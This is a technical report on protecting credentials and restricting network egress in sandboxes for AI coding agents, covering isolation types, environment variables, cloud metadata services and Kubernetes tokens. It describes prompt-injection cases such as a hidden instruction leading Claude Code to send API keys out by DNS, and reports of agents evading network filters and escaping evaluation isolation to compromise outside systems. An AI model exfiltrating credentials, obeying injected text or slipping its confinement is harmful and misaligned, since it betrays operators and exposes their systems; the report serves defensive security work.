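# Secrets and Network Egress in Sandboxes for AI Agents

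## What a sandbox confines and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex act mostly by running commands. Operators commonly run those commands in a sandbox, which is a restricted process, container or virtual machine meant to confine the code inside it.

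A sandbox protects the host's files and processes, but it does not necessarily protect credentials or restrict egress. A credential, or secret, is any value that proves a right to act, such as an API key, password, token or private key. Egress is the traffic that leaves the sandbox, and an egress policy is the set of rules that determines which outbound connections the sandbox may make. This report covers secrets and egress together because a key inside the sandbox can leave through any connection the policy permits.

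### How an agent runs commands

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) breaks the cycle into steps. The runtime, which is the software around the model, waits for an event such as a user message. It builds a prompt from the request, the session so far, stored memory and tool descriptions, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime runs that tool with the arguments the model chose, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again with the updated list. The cycle stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

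A coding agent's most important tool is the shell, and one shell command can start many programs. When the model runs the test suite, the test runner loads the project's dependencies, any of which can start processes that weren't part of the model's command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an agent application can inspect a tool call before it starts but can't see or control the subprocesses that follow. Restrictions therefore have to be enforced in the operating system or below it, where they cover every process, however it started.

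Suppose a coding agent has the ordinary job of fixing a bug in a private repository. It needs a model API, the web interface through which its runtime calls the model, and a package registry, from which it downloads the libraries that the tests use. It also needs permission to push its fix to one branch and to read one storage bucket where the team keeps test data. The runtime and the agent's commands share one sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, which describes a sandbox for this kind of work, Ghosh (2026) points out that the network, the credentials and the channel for handing back work are also the agent's three ways of doing harm.

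### What each kind of isolation separates

A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, and the operating system blocks its access to certain files and connections. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS are two tools for this. In its guide to deploying agents securely, Anthropic gives simplicity as the main advantage, since the operator needs no container image. However, the process shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let the code escape.

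A container gives the code its own view of the filesystem, the process tree and the network stack. But the code's system calls, which are requests for operations such as opening a file or sending a packet, still go to the host's kernel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, describes Docker containers as the most common way to isolate agents that execute code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, calls for stronger isolation because one kernel vulnerability is enough to let code escape the container.

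A user-space kernel sits between the container and the host kernel. gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Hostile code would have to defeat gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the host kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly as a result.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features separate the machine from the host, so a flaw in the guest's kernel does not directly compromise the host. The strength of this boundary still depends on the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and on the code that imitates hardware devices. According to Anthropic, Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, so each job can have its own machine.

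These technologies differ in how hard it is to escape from the sandbox to the host, but none of them determines which credentials the operator puts inside or where network traffic may go. If a microVM starts with a cloud key and an open network connection, hostile code can read the key and send it out without escaping the VM. In a plain container with no key and no network, the same code has nothing to steal and no way to send data out unless it exploits the kernel. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of a source directory can expose credentials that developers left among the files.

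In Ghosh's comparison of sandboxes as operators typically deploy them, containers, gVisor and Kata Containers (a microVM technology for containers) control egress only in part and do not keep keys out, while sandboxes made for agents control egress but leave the keys inside. Ghosh developed a competing system that gets full marks in every column, so the ranking warrants some caution. Other sources support the narrower point that isolation alone does not provide these controls. Anthropic describes adding a proxy outside the sandbox, for containers and microVMs alike, to filter destinations and supply credentials, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* puts network access in a separate layer from execution isolation.

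### Reading a credential, using it and sending it out

Suppose hostile code runs during the bug fix. If the repository token is stored in a file, the code can read it without sending any data out of the sandbox. It can then use the token to push a backdoor to the branch over the connection the job requires, and the attacker never needs to learn the token. The code can also exfiltrate data, which means sending it out without authorisation. That data could be the token, the private source code, or the contents of the bucket.

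A control that prevents one of these harms may not prevent the others. Blocking unknown destinations stops exfiltration to an attacker's server but not a harmful push to an allowed one. Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents its theft, but code inside can still use it if an intermediary attaches it to every request. That use ends when the operator destroys the sandbox, whereas a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

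*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities, analyses a real case in which a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys from a project's configuration file and send them out in a DNS query, the lookup that turns a name into a network address. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it mistakenly let one that triggered the lookup run without approval. An egress policy that covered DNS would have prevented the leak, as would keeping the keys out of the file.

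### Why files and network need isolation together

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, argues that a sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could read sensitive files such as SSH keys (the private keys used to log in to remote machines) and send them out over the network. The agent could also escape the sandbox and gain network access if its files were not isolated.

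Sandboxed code can escape its network rules if it can change certain files outside the agent's working directory. NVIDIA notes that some of these files run automatically, such as the settings file that a shell executes at startup. If sandboxed code adds a command to that file, the command runs the next time the developer opens a terminal, outside the sandbox and its network rules. Claude Code addresses this by blocking changes outside the working directory and routing traffic through a network proxy.

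The argument is sound, but the announcement's further claim that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" is too strong. An agent with a powerful credential for a permitted service can do damage there without writing to a forbidden file or opening a forbidden connection. Anthropic's own deployment guide warns about permissive credentials for allowed domains. The announcement also reports 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, which measures convenience rather than attacks stopped.

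NVIDIA's priorities have a similar gap. The company ranks egress controls and the block on outside writes as mandatory, but keeping secrets from the agent as only recommended. That order makes sense for exfiltration but not for misuse of a credential at a permitted service, where neither mandatory control applies.

### Where hostile behaviour comes from

In a prompt injection, text in material an agent reads makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outsider's document as one stream of text. In the bug-fix job, the bug report could contain the injected text.

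Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with major AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent also kept the manipulation out of its final answer.

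The models tested were from late 2025. Participants saw more of the conversation than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The results are also rates per attempt, so against a failure rate of 0.5%, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

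*AutoRedClaw* (2026) used 30 prepared cases. The injections succeeded in seven (23.3%) against Codex and five (16.7%) against Claude Code, a gap too small to rank the products. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests of production coding agents with success rates of 50% to 80%. These figures are not directly comparable because the attacks, models and counting methods differ, but no agent in these tests resisted every attack.

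A package's code can run when the agent installs it or starts the tests, with every right the sandbox has, so a malicious dependency can do harm without manipulating the model. Skills, which are add-on bundles of instructions and sometimes programs for agents, carry the same risk. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Dependencies can also carry prompt injections. The *Systematic Survey* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which text in dependency documentation and repository metadata led the agent to run arbitrary shell commands.

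An agent can also exceed its task without any outsider's involvement, by misunderstanding the request or working around a restriction that blocks its goal. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter did not cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI platform Hugging Face.

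### Why the design should assume hostile code

A command that reads a key file looks the same and runs with the same rights whether it came from an injected instruction, a package or the model's own plan. A defence that depends on knowing the cause would have to identify that cause before the command finishes. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system must stay secure whatever its users do. Ghosh also distrusts everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel and the helper program that Ghosh's own system installs there.

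A restriction counts as a boundary only if code in the sandbox cannot alter it. Controls inside the sandbox do not qualify, because hostile code can ignore an instruction in the prompt or change a setting that tells programs to use a proxy.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the policy should hold even when the model misbehaves. The assumption does not require a belief that the model is malicious, and the paper takes no position on that. It also grants that a robust model lightens the load on other defences. A fair objection is that such caution takes effort and gets in the way of useful work, and Anthropic accepts that a developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company that processes customer data. The easier alternative is to have a person approve each action, but Anthropic and NVIDIA both warn that people start to approve without reading.

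### Confinement, the confused deputy and least privilege

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it leaks nothing to the program's owner. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode the customer's data in it. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

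Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough, but Lampson considered it impractical. He instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The bug-fix agent's operator cannot confine the model provider or the package registry, and so has to trust them with whatever the agent sends. The pushed branch is similar to the bill in Lampson's example, since it must leave the sandbox and private data can be hidden in it. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where some leakage is tolerable, he suggested limiting how much a channel can carry. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) takes up his question for learned agents.

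*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and cannot keep them separate. Any tool outside the sandbox can become one if it acts on an agent's requests and has wider rights than the agent.

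Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. A developer's personal token violates this principle in the bug-fix job because it gives access to every repository the developer can open. The grants below would satisfy it.

| Need | Sufficient grant | What a careless grant would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | Calls to the chosen model, up to a spending limit | Other models and account settings |
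| Package registry | Downloads | Publication of packages in the owner's name |
| Private repository | Reading it and pushing to one branch | The main branch and other repositories |
| Storage bucket | Reading that bucket | Deletion, and other buckets |

Hostile code can still use the access in the middle column to spend the model budget, push a bad fix to the branch, or copy the bucket's contents into a commit. Least privilege keeps the code away from the main branch and the other buckets, and it keeps the list of services that the egress policy must permit short.

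## Credentials in environment variables, files and mounts

Operators usually give a sandbox a credential by setting an environment variable or mounting a file. Ordinary command-line tools already read keys from both places, so they work without code changes, but every other program in the sandbox can read the keys too.

### How an API key in the environment spreads

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts. The operator of the bug-fix job might supply the model API key this way, and the value may come from the shell in which a developer starts the agent, a settings file, or the platform that hosts the session. According to Anthropic, a variable set in a Claude Code settings file overrides a shell variable of the same name. OpenAI's *Environment variables* explains that Codex reads a provider's key from the variable named in its configuration.

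A new process receives a copy of its parent's environment, except for anything the parent removes. The runtime therefore passes the key to the shell, the shell passes it to the test runner, and the test runner passes it to any program that a dependency starts, though none of them needs it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that in Claude Code the key also reaches hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, and local MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

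A program can also read a key it did not inherit. Linux shows each process's starting environment as a file under `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes, and the same user's other processes can normally open that file. The blogger oldeucryptoboi writes in *The Upstream Proxy* that this is why Claude Code keeps one of its proxy tokens in a process's memory instead of in a variable. A sandbox with its own `/proc` hides outside processes from the programs inside. Claude Code's Linux sandbox normally has one, but its weaker mode, meant for use inside containers, reuses the container's `/proc` and exposes process information to sandboxed commands.

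Other copies appear by accident. A failing script may print its configuration to a build log, and a crash reporter may attach the environment to its report. A core dump, a copy of a process's memory saved after a crash, can also contain the key. When an operator sets environment variables on a container, the container engine stores them in the container's metadata, where anyone allowed to inspect the container can read them. A key passed to another program as a command-line argument appears in the process list.

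The key can also reach the model, because the runtime adds each command's output to the model's context. A single leftover debugging line can send a token to the model provider and store it in the session transcript. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blamed careless developers for 1,371 issues and traced 1,007 of them to printed or logged output. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones. Once a token is in the context, an attacker can use an injected instruction to make the model repeat it.

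Models do not reliably refuse such requests. *CredLeakBench* (2026) measured how often agents gave away credentials in response to phishing messages, which is a different setting from coding. Every model leaked some, at rates from 19.9% to 76.7% in the tests that directed the agent to act. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of those cases. When it worked autonomously, it leaked them in 1.8% of cases but also refused 88.3% of legitimate requests, compared with 6.6% when directed to act.

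### Credentials in files and mounted directories

A developer's home directory often contains more credentials than the environment variables do. AWS's command-line tool keeps keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, SSH keeps private keys in `~/.ssh`, and the package manager npm can keep a publishing token in `~/.npmrc`. Git can save passwords in a plain text file, and some developers put a token in a repository's remote address, which Git stores in the repository's own configuration. An operator who mounts the whole home directory to give the agent the right Git settings also gives it all of these credentials.

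Configuration files may also contain the agent's own login. Claude Code's `~/.claude.json` holds the user's OAuth session, which is the stored proof of a login, and settings for MCP servers. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a key a developer deletes from the current file may remain in an older copy.

A process sandbox can expose the same files without any mount. Claude Code's sandbox restricts writes to a few directories, but by default commands inside it can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` as readable under this default.

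A read-only mount stops code from replacing a key or planting a command in a startup file, but it doesn't prevent theft, because code can still read the key.

Project directories are harder to leave out of the sandbox because the agent has to work in them. Many projects keep database passwords and API keys in a file named `.env` beside the code, so mounting the project includes that file. Cluster platforms also add credential files, such as service-account tokens, which identify a running program to the platform.

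### What images, caches and snapshots retain

A container image consists of layers, and each layer records the changes that one build step made. If one step copies a `.env` file into the image and the next step deletes it, the file disappears from the finished container but remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who can download the image can extract it. A key passed as a build argument can stay in the image's history. Build caches may also keep intermediate results that contain these secrets, on the build machine or in a shared registry. Docker's build system can instead mount a secret for a single step without writing it to a layer, as long as the step does not print or copy it.

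Teams can also exclude files from a build with a list such as `.dockerignore`, but the list must be updated when the project adds new kinds of file. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes security checks for AI-written code, observes that coding assistants create these lists on request but do not update them later. It traces the leak of Claude Code's source code to a missing exclusion rule in a published package. The package contained source maps, which link compiled code to the original source, and these files included internal database URLs.

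Deleting a secret from a public repository can leave copies in its forks. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from skill repositories after a warning were still present in more than 50 independent forks. The owner has to revoke the credential, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

Snapshots can carry credentials from one session to the next. Operators save a prepared sandbox so that later sessions start faster, and a disk snapshot includes every credential file, cache and shell history that earlier commands wrote. A snapshot of a running virtual machine also saves its memory, including each process's environment variables. If an operator takes the snapshot after logging in to a service, every sandbox restored from it starts with the same login. Some platforms supply secrets only during setup and withdraw them before the agent starts, but this helps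 only if the setup commands left no copies behind.

An agent's runtime may create simpler snapshots. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in July that Codex saved the state of the developer's shell to disk, with API keys in plain text. This is one blogger's account of a fast-changing program, so operators should check what their own version writes to disk.

### How often credentials leak

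Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate under Claude Code in its own container, with mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments. Every mock credential carried a unique marker, so the researchers could trace a leak to the skill that caused it. They ran each candidate three times on its advertised task and three times on material with an injected instruction.

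Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of the affected skills, 437 leaked because of careless development and 83 were malicious. In 107 skills, the developer had written a credential directly into the published files.

Of the 520 affected skills, 394 exposed the credential in output that goes to the model, and only 68 sent credentials to an attacker's server. The paper calls 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable in normal use, which does not mean that an outsider obtained a key from each. The 3.1% is a share of published skills, and popular skills may leak more or less often than obscure ones. The initial keyword search could have missed secrets with unusual names.

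Counts from public repositories are much larger and harder to interpret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, whose detectors found 23,770,171 hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. The paper cautions that this is a vendor's measurement and that a detected secret may not have been live. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a later survey that found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP servers, and about 9% of those (2,117) were valid. Both people and agents commit secrets, so neither total measures leakage by agents.

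The same paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that helps explain why agent configuration contains so many keys. Of those servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens with limited rights and lifetimes.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched API key patterns. A match could be an invented example or an expired key, so the count is weak evidence of usable leaks.

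### Variables, mounted files and in-memory files compared

An operator who has to put a credential in the sandbox can choose among three common forms. A program can read an in-memory file like any other file, but the operating system stores it in memory instead of on disk.

| Form | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The process, any child that inherits it, and usually other processes of the same user | Until every process with a copy exits, and longer in logs or container metadata | Restart the processes with the new value |
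| Mounted secret file | Any process with permission to read the file | Until someone deletes it from the underlying storage, and longer in backups or disk snapshots | Replace the file, after which programs must read it again |
| In-memory file | Any process with permission to read the file | Until someone deletes it or the machine stops, though swapping or a memory snapshot can copy it to disk | Replace the file, after which programs must read it again |

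Hostile code that runs as the agent can read credentials in environment variables, files and mounts while the agent is working. Files are less likely than environment variables to leak credentials by accident, because child processes do not inherit their contents and crash reports rarely include them. Keeping the file in memory also leaves less on disk.

Rotation is a more practical reason to prefer files. Claude Code's cloud sessions copy their configured values into environment variables once, at startup, so a changed value reaches only new sessions. These environments have no dedicated secrets store, and Anthropic advises users not to put API keys in them.

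A credential is better protected in the private memory of another process than in an environment variable, file or mount. According to oldeucryptoboi, Claude Code's proxy process no longer needs the token file once it is running, and it blocks the debugging interface that other processes could use to inspect its memory. This protection only holds if hostile code can't take over the process. The method therefore suits a helper that makes requests on the agent's behalf, possibly with a placeholder in the sandbox, but not a test script that needs the real password.

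### Clearing the inherited environment

The runtime can remove credentials from the environment before it starts a command, for example by dropping variables whose names suggest they hold secrets. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex filter that removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. That filter misses `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password, and `PGPASSWORD`, which holds a PostgreSQL password. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, the documentation for another filtering tool, warns that name patterns miss variables named according to an organisation's own conventions.

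Claude Code has an optional setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, that removes environment variables from every process it starts, including hooks and local MCP servers, based on the form of the value as well as the name. However, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that the setting leaves GitHub tokens, proxy settings and Git configuration variables in place, so the repository token in the bug-fix job could easily remain. An operator can remove that token by name through the sandbox's credential settings, but those apply only to sandboxed shell commands, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of names.

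An allowlist is safer because it keeps out a new secret whatever its name. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives an example that passes only `PATH`, which lists where the shell looks for programs, and `HOME`, the location of the home directory. Some tools will fail until the operator adds the variables they need. Tools can also still read the files in the home directory.

Bernstein, a tool that launches agents from several vendors, applies an allowlist to environment variables before the agent starts. It still passes the model API key, because the agent needs it to call its model. The allowlist doesn't protect the key after launch, so the agent's runtime has to remove it from the environment of the commands it runs and prevent those commands from reading the runtime's own environment through `/proc`.

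### Denying reads

A coding agent can read a file with its built-in file tool or by running a shell command, and a guide from the University of Vermont warns that a control on one may not cover the other. Claude Code has different rules for each. Its permission system applies Read deny rules when it checks a tool call before it runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox's `denyRead` entries on shell commands and the processes they start.

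The table shows the behaviour that Anthropic's documentation described in autumn 2026 for a command that stays in the sandbox with file isolation turned on.

| Setting | Built-in Read tool | `cat` on the file | A script that opens the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read deny rule, no sandbox | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Read deny rule with the sandbox | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `denyRead` entry with the sandbox | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

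Without the sandbox, Claude Code applies Read deny rules to the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, but not to a recursive search that never names the file or a Python script that opens it. With the sandbox on, Claude Code merges these rules into the sandbox's configuration, so they cover those cases too. It does not merge the sandbox's `denyRead` entries into the Read deny rules, so an operator who writes only a `denyRead` entry leaves the file open to the agent's own Read tool. The same is true of entries that deny a file in the sandbox's credential settings.

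Reehals (2026), in *Claude Code sandbox*, wrongly states that a Read deny rule does not affect a sandboxed `cat .env`, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation. His advice to set both kinds of rule is harmless, and he correctly warns that if an operator blocks the home directory and then allows reads of the project inside it, the project's `.env` file becomes readable again unless a narrower rule denies it.

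The sandbox also has to be running, and it is off by default. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the operator has configured it to stop. Hooks, local MCP servers and commands the operator has excluded always run outside the sandbox. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends asking the agent to attempt the forbidden read and confirming that it fails. That test should use both the file tool and a script.

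Anthropic's solution to the divided rules is to run the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine. The same boundary then applies to both routes, and operators don't need a deny rule for a credential file they never mount.

### Separate users and fresh sandboxes

An operator can run the agent's commands under a different user account from the one that owns the credentials. File permissions then stop the commands from reading the owner's private files, and the kernel stops them from reading the environment variables of the owner's processes. This protection fails if the commands can gain root access, which is common in containers where everything runs as root. It also cannot protect a credential that the commands need. For example, if a test must log in to a database, the account running the test must be able to read the password, so a hostile dependency in the same test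 can read it too.

A fresh sandbox for each task removes the files, caches and shell history left by the previous task. It also limits how long hostile code can run. But each new sandbox starts with everything in its image, mounts and startup configuration, so a key in any of those places is available every time. On a cloud machine, hostile code may also be able to request a new key over the network, even if none is stored in the sandbox.

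## Cloud metadata services and workload identities

Programs on a machine rented from a cloud provider can often obtain credentials that nobody stored there. The operator attaches an identity to the machine, such as a role that may read certain storage buckets, and programs request temporary credentials for that identity when they need them. The operator therefore doesn't have to keep a long-lived key in a file. However, the platform gives the credentials to any program that can reach the address that serves them, including hostile code in a sandbox. Credentials that code can use merely because of where it runs are called ambient credentials.

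### How a metadata request works

Suppose the bug-fix agent runs on an AWS virtual machine, and the operator has attached a role so that the tests can read the team's storage bucket. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each run a metadata service, which a machine can query at 169.254.169.254 for facts about itself. Routers do not forward traffic to this link-local address, so computers elsewhere on the internet cannot contact the service directly.

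A test that reads the bucket gets its credentials as follows:

1. AWS's software library looks for a key in the usual places, such as environment variables and configuration files, and finds none. As the hosting company Convox explains, the library then turns to the metadata service as a last resort.
2. The library sends a web request to the metadata address and receives the name of the machine's role.
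3. It requests credentials for that role. The reply contains a key identifier, a secret key, a token that marks them as temporary, and an expiry time, usually a few hours away.
4. The library signs its request to the storage service with these values, and AWS checks whether the role permits the request.
5. Shortly before the credentials expire, the library fetches new ones.

No step checks which program sends the requests, so a malicious dependency in the same test suite can send them too and receive the same reply.

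Google Cloud and Azure work similarly. Google returns an access token for the service account attached to the machine, and Azure returns a token that lets the machine's managed identity use one named service. On all three platforms, the credentials permit everything the operator granted the identity, whether or not the current task needs it. They also normally work from any computer, although on AWS the operator can add a condition to the role that blocks their use outside the operator's own network.

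### Session tokens and required headers

AWS's original metadata service answers any plain web request, which is dangerous even if no hostile code runs on the machine. Many web applications fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to preview a page. If the user supplies the metadata service's address, the application may fetch the machine's credentials and display them. In this attack, called server-side request forgery, the attacker usually controls only the address, not the request's type or headers.

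Google Cloud and Azure therefore refuse requests that lack a particular header. Version 2 of AWS's service requires a session token, which a program gets by sending a PUT request, a type that applications rarely use to fetch pages. The program must then include the token in a header on every later request.

| Service | What the request needs | Limit on network distance |
|---|---|---|
| AWS version 1 | Nothing | None |
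| AWS version 2 | A session token from an earlier PUT request | A hop limit on the reply that carries the token |
| Google Cloud | The header `Metadata-Flavor: Google` | None |
| Azure | The header `Metadata: true` | None |

The headers and session tokens stop simple request forgery, but they do not stop code in the sandbox, because a hostile script can add the header or send the PUT request itself. Only the hop limit might keep such a script from getting a credential, and whether it does depends on how the sandbox connects to the network.

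### When the hop limit stops a container

Every internet packet carries a number that limits how many times machines may forward it. Each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one and discards the packet if the result is zero. AWS lets the operator set this number for the reply that carries the session token.

Suppose the hop limit is one and the agent's container has its own network, joined to the host by a virtual bridge. The container's PUT request reaches the metadata service, which sends back a token. The reply arrives at the host with its hop limit still at one. Forwarding it across the bridge would reduce the limit to zero, so the host discards the packet and the container never receives the token.

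If the container shares the host's network instead, the host doesn't need to forward the reply, so code in the container can read the token. The same is true of a process sandbox without its own network. With a hop limit of two, the reply also reaches a container on the bridge. Operators sometimes choose two because their containerised applications need the machine's role.

The limit also does little while version 1 is on, because code can then skip the session token. *Blocking IMDS Access on Karpenter NodePools*, a guide for operators of Kubernetes clusters on AWS, therefore sets the limit to one and requires version 2. These settings prevent containers on a separate network from fetching credentials but still allow the machine's own management programs to do so.

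### Metadata credentials in hosted agent runtimes

Some cloud providers host the agent, so the customer never configures the underlying machine. Security researchers have found that code in these runtimes can also fetch credentials from a metadata service.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a code interpreter that runs model-written code in a Firecracker microVM. The interpreter's sandbox mode restricts the code's network access. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in this mode could still read S3, AWS's storage service. Nobody had mounted the storage as a directory, so the code had to be using credentials for the interpreter's execution role, the identity that AWS gives to the running code. Those credentials came from a metadata service inside the microVM. Sandbox mode kept the code from contacting most AWS services, but anyone who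 copied the credentials out could use the role's other permissions from elsewhere.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports the same design in AgentCore's agent runtime, browser and harness for running agents. A cloud user with one particular permission can read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role without involving the model, so safeguards on the model's behaviour do not prevent this.

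The runtime's metadata service at first did not require session tokens, which left agents open to request forgery. In response, AWS moved to version 2 and revised its documentation, and new agents have accepted only version 2 since 14 February 2026. Customers with older runtimes should check the setting, which Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* classes as a medium risk. Code in the microVM can still request a session token and use it to get the role's credentials, so customers still have to limit what the role permits.

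Google's equivalent is Vertex AI Agent Engine. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deployed a test agent with a tool that queried the metadata service (Unit 42, *Double Agents*; The Hacker News, 2026). The tool returned credentials for a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can reach the customer's resources. By default, this account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download container images from private repositories that belonged to Google.

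The test shows what a prompt injection or hostile dependency could reach once it ran code in someone else's agent, but not how an outsider would get code in there, because the researchers wrote and deployed the malicious agent themselves. The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used for, covered Gmail and Drive, but by default the account had no permission to read anything in them.

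Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It confirmed that the default service agent could not alter Google's production images, and it has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Customers still have to apply the main remedy themselves. Google recommends that they replace the default service agent with their own service account, restricted to the permissions their AI agent needs.

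In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe a different way to reach a similar service account. They found that default settings in Agent Engine, and in Vertex AI's service for the computing framework Ray, let users with few permissions take on the wider permissions of a service agent. An operator who reviews only human users' permissions would miss this.

### Service-account tokens and identities for pods

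Kubernetes adds a second source of ambient credentials. It runs containers in groups called pods, on machines called nodes. An AWS node usually has its own role, which it needs for tasks such as downloading images and joining the cluster. Unless something blocks the metadata address, any pod on the node can request that role's credentials. According to Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)*, all pods in Azure's Kubernetes service can also reach the address by default. The option to block access is still in preview, and Microsoft does not intend it for production use.

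Kubernetes also places a service-account token in every pod by default, as a file at a fixed path. The token is a signed statement of which service account the pod uses. It includes an expiry time and an audience, the service that should accept it. The default audience is the Kubernetes API, through which programs manage the cluster, and the service account's permissions determine what the token can do there. Other services that check the audience will reject the token.

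The tokens nominally last about an hour, but their expiry gives limited protection. Kubernetes replaces the token file before the token expires, so code in a running pod can read the file again. By default, the cluster also accepts these automatic tokens for up to a year, so that older programs that never reread the file keep working. Kubernetes does reject a token once its pod no longer exists.

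The bug-fix agent never needs to manage the cluster, so its operator can set `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` to stop Kubernetes from automatically giving the agent a service account token.

A pod that needs cloud storage can have its own cloud identity. Kubernetes gives the pod another token, whose audience is the cloud provider. The provider exchanges that token for temporary credentials with the permissions of one role. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure offer versions of this. The bug-fix pod could then read its bucket while other pods on the same node could not.

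On AWS, a pod with its own narrow role can still request the node's broader role from the metadata service, so the operator also has to block the pod's access to that service. Google's workload identity system intercepts metadata requests from pods and returns the pod's own identity, but pods that share the node's network can still reach the node's credentials.

### Which defences to apply first

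The most reliable defence is to attach no role, because the metadata service then has no cloud credentials to return. In the bug-fix job, only the storage bucket requires a cloud identity, so the machine needs no role if the operator copies the test data into the sandbox before the agent starts. Many existing identities may also be unnecessary. In a post about AI workloads, Microsoft reports that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive.

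If the tests must read the bucket while they run, the next best choice is a role that can read that bucket and do nothing else. Operators should write this role themselves, since the Vertex AI findings show how broad a provider's default can be.

Some machines, such as Kubernetes nodes, need a role that the sandboxes on them do not. The operator then has to keep the sandbox from reaching the metadata address. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* recommends either requiring version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of one, or adding a network rule that blocks the address for every pod that does not share the host's network. It also recommends starting a throwaway pod to confirm that it cannot reach the credentials.

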